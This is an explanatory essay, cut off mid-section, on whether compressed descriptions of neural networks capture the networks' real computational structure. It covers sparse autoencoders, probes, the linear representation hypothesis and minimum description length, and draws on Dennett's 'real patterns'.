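# Whether compressed internal representations of a neural network reflect its real computational structure

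## What is compressed, and what would count as real structure

A neural network is a program made of simple numerical operations. Engineers choose how the operations are arranged, but a training procedure adjusts the numbers they use, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. A large language model has billions of weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such networks produce their outputs, often by replacing all or part of a network with a description small enough to study. Some of these descriptions predict the network's behaviour very well, but researchers disagree about what that establishes.

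Suppose a researcher gives a language model a thousand requests, some harmless and some harmful, and records the several thousand numbers that one layer produces for each. She finds that three combinations of these numbers are enough to predict, nearly every time, whether the model will answer or refuse, even for kinds of requests that nobody has given the model before. She may have found how the model comes to refuse. But she may only have found three quantities that correlate with refusal and play no part in producing it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

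### Layers, directions and dictionaries

Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a series of layers that all add to one running total. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, h. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then performs a calculation at each position separately:

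h′ = h + Attn(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, it equals, at any depth, the starting list plus everything the components have added so far, so a researcher can ask what each component added.

An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces for a given input, and can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, how far an activation extends along a direction can measure how strongly a concept is present. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a text is in French.

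The MLP's hidden units are its neurons. The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the list to a larger number of neurons, σ acts on each neuron separately (the classic choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero), and W₂ brings the result back to the original size. Because σ acts on one neuron at a time, the neurons are natural axes for that space. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation.

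Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many gave this up because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers began looking for features instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. The dispute concerns the first sense, in which a feature is a proposed unit for describing a network's insides, usually a direction tied to a concept. Much of the disagreement is about whether features are also the units the network itself uses.

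One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². If each feature is on one time in a hundred, a readout that uses this rule accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each. The best linear readout accounts for at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because they can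 also occur when features do not overlap. If two features each lie along a separate neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z, the sparse code, in which most entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions that correspond to the non-zero entries:

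z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary of directions, and each entry of z is a latent. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises the total magnitude of the entries of z. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by scaling z down and D up, without using fewer latents.

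The dictionary shortens the description of each input, which needs only a few latents, but the dictionary itself may be very large. One for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so 34 million latents are not evidence that the model has 34 million features.

### Four objects of compression

Researchers compress at least four different things, and a success with one need not carry over to another.

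The most accessible thing to compress is behaviour, the relation between inputs and outputs. A large table of a model's output probabilities, with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns, may be reproducible from a few numbers per row and column. Such a description needs no access to the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compress activations. On their own, they describe what is present at one place in the network, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it.

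The weights are a third thing that can be compressed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into simple pieces that add up to the originals. Each piece is a matrix that reads along one direction and writes along another. Shi and colleagues report that the method split a language model of about 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. The stated aim is to find parts of the network's computation that have a short description length, meaning they can be described in few bits, and that together still account for the whole.

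Finally, researchers can compress the steps of the computation by picking out a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the keys") in Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

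The refusal researcher compressed activations and judged the result by how well it predicted behaviour. If she draws a conclusion, it will be about the network's computational steps, and the difficulty is in inferring those steps from compressed activations that predict behaviour.

### A table and a routine

Structure is an organisation of parts and steps that a network uses in its computation. A summary describes regularities in the network's activations or behaviour, whether or not the computation uses them. A description is faithful if its parts and steps correspond to those the network uses. Every faithful description is also a summary, but not every summary is faithful.

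Suppose two devices add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the units, carries a one if they total ten or more, adds the tens, and continues this way for as many digits as it receives. Both give the same answers within the range. Someone who is shown 1,000 of these answers and asked for a short description will write "a + b", and that formula will correctly predict the remaining 9,000.

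This description is about as good as a compression can be, but as an account of how the devices work it is incomplete for the routine and wrong for the table, since nothing inside the table device adds. The table is regular because whoever filled it in could add. Similarly, a network's outputs may be regular because its training data were.

Two tests could tell the devices apart. The first is to ask for 100 + 5, which is out-of-distribution, meaning that it lies outside the range of inputs used so far. The table has no cell for it. The second is to intervene, that is, to change something inside each device and observe the effect. Overwriting one cell of the table changes one answer. Disabling the carry from the units in the other device changes 4,500 answers, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of unit digits sum to ten or more.

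Some interpretability methods cannot, even in principle, distinguish between two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output and provide the same explanation for both models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the function from text to output as a sufficient description of what a language model does, and the process behind that function as something to explain separately.

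A network could also add by some method other than a lookup table or schoolbook carrying. A small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, used a Fourier method, which works with waves instead of digits. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The form of a description can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a model's addition with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP's input-output behaviour, and found a separate lookup-table latent for each sum. This could mean that the model stores a table, but it could equally mean that a format made of separate latents makes an addition routine look like one. They then proposed a different format, built from linear maps that switch on for particular inputs.

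Philosophers have made the same distinction in other sciences. Williams and colleagues cite the contrast between mechanistic models and merely descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal structure. Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in philosophy of mind, an internal state usually has to do more than track something in the world to count as representing it. It must also play the right role in the system, which depends on how other parts use it. Neither distinction requires a system to have only one real structure. A body has both organs and cells, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition either.

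### Six levels of claim

Several claims lie between "this predicts well" and "this is how the network works", and researchers easily confuse them. Shi and colleagues distinguish six. In the table, a readout is any rule for recovering a feature's value from an activation. Shi and colleagues call this a decoder, but it is different from an SAE's decoder.

| Claim about a feature | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
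|---|---|---|
| Statistically encoded | The activation carries some information about the feature | A readout that beats a stated guess made without the activation |
| Accessible | A stated kind of readout recovers the feature's value within a stated tolerance | Accuracy of that readout over a stated range of inputs |
| Identified | The directions found are the ones that make up the activations, up to order, sign and length | A match with known directions, or a proof whose assumptions hold for the case |
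| Able to replace the activation | The network behaves the same when the reconstruction takes the activation's place | A run with the reconstruction spliced in, compared with a normal run |
| Causally deployed | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Interventions on the feature, with measurements of what follows |
| Mechanistically faithful | The account predicts the effects of changes that played no part in fitting it | Correct forecasts of new interventions, inside the network and at its output |

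Shi and colleagues do not present the order of these claims as a chain of implications. A higher claim can hold without a lower one, for instance when a later layer uses a feature without recovering its value within the chosen tolerance. At every step up, there are also known cases where the lower claim holds and the higher one fails.

The two features packed into one number are an example. The number encodes both, but no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either, so a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that is present.

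A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that, for any two input features, a linear readout from a suitable random one-layer MLP can tell whether both are on, even though the MLP has had no training. A probe that finds such a combination in a trained network may therefore have found something that would have been there without training. Trained networks also carry information they do not need. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task, and they treat the information one can decode and the information the computation uses as separate findings. The evidence so far shows only that the three refusal numbers make refusal accessible, not that the network uses them.

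An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions. A different design recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in the same setting, so it was possible to find them. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so researchers cannot check whether an SAE has found them.

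Even if the directions are right, the latents may have the wrong values, because the sparsity penalty shrinks them and makes the reconstructed activation smaller than the original. Latents may also fail to activate. In a toy setting, Bal (2026) examined 22 features whose directions an SAE had matched closely. Of the matching latents, 2 never activated when their feature was present in a well-trained SAE, compared with up to 17 in a degraded one.

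Replacing an activation with its reconstruction tests the reconstruction as a whole, so success doesn't show whether each part reflects real structure. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that devoted 593 latents to directions close to a single high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A replacement can also match the original exactly for a trivial reason. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for an 18-layer model that matches it perfectly on a given prompt because error terms add back whatever the interpretable part misses. By their measure, 39 per cent of the influence from input to output passed through those error terms.

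Interventions come closest to what the refusal researcher wants. A November 2025 report in the series *Circuits Updates* describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, accuracy dropped to 48.1 per cent. Suppressing a single "refusal" latent raised it to 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the latent matters on these questions, but much weaker evidence about what it does, because the report includes no broad check of side effects. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the network's response to its removal.

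To count as faithful, an account has to predict the results of interventions that nobody has yet tried. A May 2026 instalment of *Circuits Updates* reports a small test of this kind. A language model had to pick, from groups of three to five similar-looking latents, the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each latent. Adding the latents' downstream connections, which show some of the steps in the computation, improved the score to 0.381, but most of the error remained.

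A summary can satisfy the first four claims in the table, but real structure requires at least causal deployment. A full account of that structure also requires faithfulness, because listing the parts that matter does not explain how they work together.

Researchers disagree about what a compressed description should describe and what it must achieve to count as real structure. Some hold that a short description that keeps predicting new data captures something real, since an accidental pattern is unlikely to be both short and predictive. Others hold that the directions learned by SAEs and similar methods are the network's own variables. A third group looks for structure in the weights and steps of the computation, and regards activations as traces of it. Some oppose the search for new units altogether, arguing that neurons are already the units of computation and that researchers gave up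 on them too early. Others see no need to settle whether the network works as described, as long as the description predicts what the network will do.

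## The view that a short description which predicts has found something real

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosophy of mind. People predict each other's behaviour by assuming that others have beliefs and desires, and the predictions usually come true. Philosophers disagree about whether this success shows that beliefs exist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a middle position that he called mild realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point, not a piece of matter, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but has no use.

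### The striped frames

Dennett used six small pictures, which he called frames, to explain what makes a pattern real. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white along each row, starting with black, so a frame without noise shows five black squares. Random noise flipped 1 per cent of the dots in frame D, 10 per cent in B, 25 per cent in A and C, 33 per cent in E and 50 per cent in F. The squares are obvious in D and have disappeared in F.

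Someone who wants to send a frame to a friend can list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. She can also send the rule for the stripes followed by the exceptions, which is much shorter if there are few exceptions. Dennett defines a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Data with no such description are random in a sense defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

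The saving is easy to work out. If noise flips each dot independently with probability p, an efficient code for the flips needs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. Multiplying by 900 gives the cost of the noise. The table adds 40 bits for stating the rule and the noise rate, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Frame | Dots flipped | Bits for the noise | Total with the rule | Saving over the bit map |
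|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 113 | 787 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 462 | 438 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 770 | 130 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 863 | 37 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 940 | −40 |

Frame F has no stripes by this definition, although the program that printed it contained the rule for them. Dennett accepts this because he regards a pattern as something an observer could in principle detect. His definition is about the data, not the process that produced them.

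The amount of data matters too. At 45 per cent noise, the stripes would save less than seven bits in 900 dots, which is fewer bits than it takes to state the rule. In 90,000 dots they would save about 650. Dennett describes a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger body of data, so a faint pattern can turn out to be real when more of the data are included.

### Why short descriptions predict

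Dennett's other test is whether someone could get rich by betting on the pattern. He remarks that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but people have made money from those patterns only by selling them.

Saving bits and winning bets are closely related. Suppose a gambler bets on every dot of frame A at even odds, always putting three quarters of her money on the colour that the stripes predict and one quarter on the other. A correct prediction multiplies her money by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. After 675 correct predictions and 225 wrong ones, her money has doubled about 170 times, which matches the number of bits that the stripes save (900 − 730), not counting the bits needed to state the rule. The two numbers match because every code corresponds to a set of forecasts, in which an outcome with forecast probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a message can only be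 short if the forecasts gave high probability to what occurred.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this into a method for choosing between models. The best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to state the data with the model's help. The first term stops anyone from winning by memorising. Someone who memorised frame A dot for dot could reproduce it perfectly. But as a forecast of a new frame with the same amount of noise, the memorised copy would be wrong about 37.5 per cent of the dots, because noise in either frame can cause a mismatch (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The bare rule for the stripes would be wrong about only 25 per cent. The memorised exceptions cost hundreds of bits and make the predictions worse.

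Learning theory has a general version of this point. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that takes k bits to state has an error rate on new data that exceeds its error rate on the n items already seen by no more than

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a 40-bit rule, 900 dots and δ = 0.05, this margin is 13 percentage points. Stripes that fail on 25 per cent of the dots in frame A should therefore fail on at most 38 per cent of the dots in new frames, which is still better than chance. For a 900-bit rule the margin is 59 points, which guarantees nothing. The result assumes that errors on different items are independent and that new and old data come from the same source, so it doesn't apply to out-of-distribution data.

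The length of a description includes the length of the model it uses. If the layer has 4,000 numbers and the refusal researcher states each at 8 bits, her three directions take 96,000 bits, while the thousand decisions to answer or refuse contain at most 1,000. Her description therefore fails to compress those decisions. Her success with new requests is a much better argument that she has found something real, because the directions are already specified by then and only her errors add to the length.

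### Redundant patterns

By Dennett's definition, many patterns are real. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown. Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown uses a more laborious rule that captures some regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett counts both patterns as real.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test than Dennett's in 2007, and McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) quotes their definition in full. To be real, a pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. It must also allow a more economical encoding than the bit map, and no simpler real pattern may predict the same things. They measure economy by logical depth, roughly the computation needed to rebuild the data from a compact description, rather than by length.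 The rule "the top five rows have stripes" passes Dennett's test, but it is redundant because the equally simple rule for all ten rows predicts everything it does.

McAllister argues that neither prediction nor economy can separate real patterns from spurious ones, because any data set equals any chosen pattern plus a remainder. A pattern that predicts badly is still present in the new data, only with more noise, and he thinks any particular noise limit is arbitrary. In Dennett's frames, at least, chance is a natural limit. Betting at even odds on a pattern that is right half the time earns nothing on average, and Dennett asks only for predictions that beat chance.

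McAllister's argument against economy is harder to answer. Suppose a cause leaves a pattern in the data, and that pattern gives the shortest description. An experimenter could change the other causes to produce new data that still contain the pattern but that a different pattern compresses better. The first cause would be as real as before, so the best compression of a single data set is an unreliable guide to causes. The same problem arises with networks, because the dictionary that best compresses a layer's activations depends partly on which texts the researcher ran through the model. McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real. A more modest response would be to check whether a description remains good when the inputs change.

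### The process behind a pattern

Dennett made a second set of frames to show that similar patterns can come from different processes. He scattered black dots around five centres, densely near each centre and more thinly further out, leaving no edges. Then he applied a filter that repeatedly picked a strip three dots high and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Edges gradually appeared, and the result resembled the noisy stripes in the first set. A careful viewer can tell the two sets apart, because the second process puts more edges slightly out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as stripes.

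Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour matches a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain, much as the rule for the stripes was present in the program that printed the first frames. Dennett replied that many small processes could together produce an orderly result without any of them following the rule that describes it. A pattern in a network's behaviour can therefore be real in Dennett's sense even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the pattern's parts.

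Dennett writes in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has already found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Passers-by's beliefs about what the sign means predict the crowd better than its typeface does. Dennett declined to say whether his position was realism or instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction.

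### Description length in interpretability

At the extreme, the usual SAE training objective favours a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in the data. Such a dictionary needs only one latent per input, but it amounts to a lookup table. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) noted this bias towards extremely wide and sparse dictionaries and proposed judging SAEs by description length instead.

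They treat an SAE as a way of communicating an activation to somebody else. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. Naming one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, and naming one of 1,048,576 takes 20. Suppose the smaller dictionary needs 20 active latents for each input and the larger one needs 16 to be equally accurate. With 8 bits for each value, describing an activation takes 20 × (14 + 8) = 440 bits with the smaller dictionary and 16 × (20 + 8) = 448 with the larger one. The sparser description is therefore longer, even before counting the dictionaries themselves.

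Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey argued that counting bits could help avoid unwanted feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one useful latent with several narrower ones. They also required that people be able to understand each feature separately. When they trained SAEs this way on images of handwritten digits, they found the features easier to interpret, though their judgement was qualitative and the data set was very simple.

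*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* applies the MDL principle to whole networks. Here the researcher has to communicate the function that the network computes, and the explanation serves as the model. Because researchers know the weights exactly, they do not have to allow for noisy measurements. The paper therefore sets a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be and looks for the simplest one within that limit.

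It represents a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes some function. The cost of an explanation is then

L = L(representation) + L(interpretation)

The representation cost covers the wiring and the functions in the boxes. The interpretation cost covers relating those functions to human concepts. A researcher can try to lower the total by compressive refinement, redrawing the diagram with simpler parts without changing what it computes or raising the representation cost. The total can rise instead, for example if the new parts are nonlinear and harder to relate to familiar concepts. The paper proves that a refinement gives an explanation at least as short as before if and only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises.

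A corollary is that every compressive refinement meets this condition, provided that the code is "comonotonic" with interpretability. This means that whenever the code gives one diagram a description no longer than another's, the parts of the first are also no harder to interpret. The corollary follows almost directly from this assumption, because if a shorter diagram is never harder to interpret, shortening the diagram can't lengthen the explanation. Whether the assumption holds for real networks is an empirical question. The paper calls the view that it does explanatory optimism, treats it as a conjecture, and points out that methods based on compression have often produced interpretable results.

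A shorter diagram may also misdescribe what happens inside the original boxes. A refinement has to preserve the function of each box, but it can redraw the inside in any way that computes the same function. The device that adds by looking up answers in a table is an example. If the first diagram shows it as a single box, an adding routine with a carry is a legitimate and much shorter refinement, even though the device doesn't work that way. The routine no longer qualifies if the first diagram shows each of the table's 10,000 cells as a separate box. The result therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided the network before compressing it.

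### Grammar as a real pattern

Grammar is a concrete case that linguists have recently debated. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject both the claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the claim that they make linguistic theory obsolete. They argue that grammatical structure is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, whether people are born with it or learn it from statistics.

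One of their examples is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few such cases. The concept of a grammatical subject is therefore a short description that accurately predicts what the model will do. But a model can sometimes succeed on a test without using grammar. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on parts of a standard set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though not as well as a neural model. They recommend more tightly controlled sentences and experiments on the models' internal states.

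In one of the commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether these real patterns are in the sentences that people and models produce or in the minds of speakers. They also questioned an analogy with the Game of Life, which Dennett had used. In this game, each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict the grid's future without working out every cell. Gliders emerge from simple, exact rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a tidy grammar emerging from a messy network. Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that if the analogy holds, formal grammar might be the underlying rule rather than the emergent pattern.

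Raphaël Millière objected that the term "real pattern" is too broad, because many stable statistical regularities qualify. Linguists have traditionally understood a grammar as a hypothesis about an algorithm, a series of steps that builds and transforms structured representations. Millière thinks researchers can test such hypotheses directly by replacing part of a model's activations with those from a different sentence and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. He would treat algorithms that pass such tests as a special class of real patterns.

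In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say beliefs are a better analogy for grammatical concepts than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never had the thought, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. The concept is still useful for prediction. They think grammatical concepts plausibly work the same way, and can be real without matching any single mechanism in a brain or network. They share Millière's enthusiasm for experiments on models' internals but expect less clear-cut answers, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

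Their reply is a good defence of grammar as a real pattern, but it gives up a stronger conclusion about the network. If a pattern can be real without corresponding to any particular mechanism, showing that it is real does not reveal the mechanism. Millière's proposal would reveal more, but it relies on intervention, not just on a short description that predicts well.

### The choice of coding language

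The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A few bits could describe frame F in a language with a one-letter word for it. Dennett replies in a footnote that a general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a typical name would be as long as the bit map.

Less contrived languages also differ. If the sender gives the position of each flipped dot as a ten-bit number, the 90 exceptions in frame B take 900 bits instead of the 422 they took with the better code, and the saving disappears. A poor language can therefore hide a pattern. But a language fixed in advance is very unlikely to make a random frame look patterned, because there are too few short messages to cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible frames. If coin tosses decided the colour of every dot, the chance that such a code could shorten the frame by 130 bits, as with frame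 A, would be at most 1 in 2¹³⁰.

A theorem also limits how much the choice of language matters. If two languages can each express every possible program, the lengths of their shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a constant. That constant is the length of a program that translates between the languages. It does not depend on the data, so it matters less as the data grow. However, no general method can find the shortest description, and the formats that interpretability researchers use cannot express every possible program.

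So the objection does little to weaken the claim that there is some pattern in the data. It matters more when researchers use length to choose between two descriptions that are both shorter than the bit map. In the earlier example, the smaller SAE dictionary gave the shorter description, at 440 bits against 448. If each value takes 16 bits instead of 8, the larger dictionary gives the shorter one, at 576 bits against 600. Researchers can make the choice of precision less arbitrary by using the coarsest values that leave the network's behaviour unchanged. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* instead recommends a code that favours the properties one expects to be interpretable, such as sparsity or hierarchy. This may be a good way to find explanations that people can understand. But a description that is short in such a code is short partly because it has the form that the researchers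 expected, so its shortness is weaker evidence that the network has that form too.

### Patterns that belong to the data

A pattern in a network's activations may also come from the network's inputs. Suppose every input to a layer is a mixture of three fixed patterns, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. The activations will lie in a space of at most three dimensions, whatever W is, so three directions will describe them perfectly, even for new inputs of the same kind. This description is short and predictive, and the pattern is real, but the description would have been just as short for a different network. For this reason, some researchers distinguish features of the activations from features of the model.

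One answer is that trained networks are not arbitrary, because a network has to respond to the patterns in text to predict it well. Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar solutions. Philip Resnik, another commentator, objects that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. They probably would, but they would be wrong to infer from a shark's success at hunting that it uses echoes. Similarly, convergence gives researchers a reason to look for the data's patterns inside a network, but it isn't evidence that the network computes with them.

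A better answer is to compress the network's function instead of its activations, as *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* does. A different W then generally needs a different description. But if researchers check the description's accuracy only on ordinary text, it can again succeed by relying on regularities in the text. The paper also allows them to check it on data from interventions, which can rule out descriptions that fit ordinary text but get the causes wrong. The evidence about the network then comes mainly from the interventions, and researchers use length to choose among the remaining descriptions.

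## The view that learned directions are the network's own variables

A computer program keeps its intermediate results in variables. A payroll program, for example, might store hours worked and the hourly wage in two variables and multiply them in a later line. Some researchers think that neural networks also have variables, that each variable is a direction in activation space, and that an SAE can find them. If they are right, the entries in an SAE's dictionary are the quantities that the network itself writes, stores and reads, as well as a short description of the activations.

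### The linear representation hypothesis

Stated in full, the linear representation hypothesis is that the activation h for an input x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h(x) ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction for one feature, fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength, which is usually zero, and c is a constant. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who described two parts of the claim in July 2024: features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. An ambiguous reference to Monday should therefore add a shorter vector in the Monday direction than a clear reference would.

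The equation alone is a very weak claim, because any list of 4,000 numbers is a weighted sum of 4,000 coordinate axes. It becomes a real hypothesis if we also require that few strengths are non-zero at once and that the network treats the directions as units. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features that a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. Under the strong version, every mechanism can be described in terms of features. Each strength in a later layer is some function g(f₁, …, fₙ) of the strengths in an earlier one, and whatever the sum leaves out behaves like noise.

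Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, adds an often unstated assumption called monosemanticity, the idea that each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong version, and implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

### The case for directions

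One argument for the hypothesis comes from the way networks read their own activations. Each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum, w·h + b. If h is a sum of features, then, leaving out the constants,

w·h = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₙ(w·dₙ)

If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, a neuron with w = dᵢ reads fᵢ exactly. Attention modules also begin by multiplying the activation by matrices, so they can read features in the same way. Components can write features just as easily, because each adds its output to the residual stream. A network could instead represent a concept by whether an even or odd number of coordinates are positive, but later layers would need extra neurons to decode it. This is a reason to expect training to favour linear codes, though other codes are possible.

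The next argument is that a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has at most 4,000 directions that are all at exact right angles to one another. But two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, in size, where 0 means a right angle. In d dimensions, one can choose at least exp(ε²d/4) directions so that no pair has a cosine larger than ε in size. For 4,000 dimensions, that is over 20,000 directions if ε is 0.1 and over five billion if ε is 0.15.

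Superposition causes interference between features. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions in a d-dimensional space are random, reading one feature picks up an error of typical size √(k/d). When d is 4,000, 50 active features produce an error of about 0.11, which is small beside a strength of 1. With 2,000 active features, the error is about 0.71, which makes the reading nearly useless. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active, which is why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for sparse codes.

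Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers made these arguments much more persuasive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and described more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents that responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. One latent, for security vulnerabilities, responded to both insecure code and abstract discussion of the subject.

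Some results also suggested that the latents were steps in a calculation. When the model had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the active latents included ones for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capitals. A model that worked out the answer in stages would need roughly these concepts. But Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) that Templeton and colleagues had only a few examples this clear, and that the latents' activity does not show how they interact.

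SAEs are still in use, but the large laboratories have become less interested in complete catalogues of features. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved substantially towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still calls SAEs a valuable tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue for going back to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but they say that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features or directions.

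### What it means for a direction to be real

A researcher who calls a direction real may mean that it carries information, that it is special within its subspace, or that the network computes with it. A probe can show that a direction carries information, but the best direction for a probe might not be the one the network uses.

Suppose a network represents the truth of a statement, t, and its formality, s, along directions 45 degrees apart:

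h = t(1, 0) + s(0.71, 0.71)

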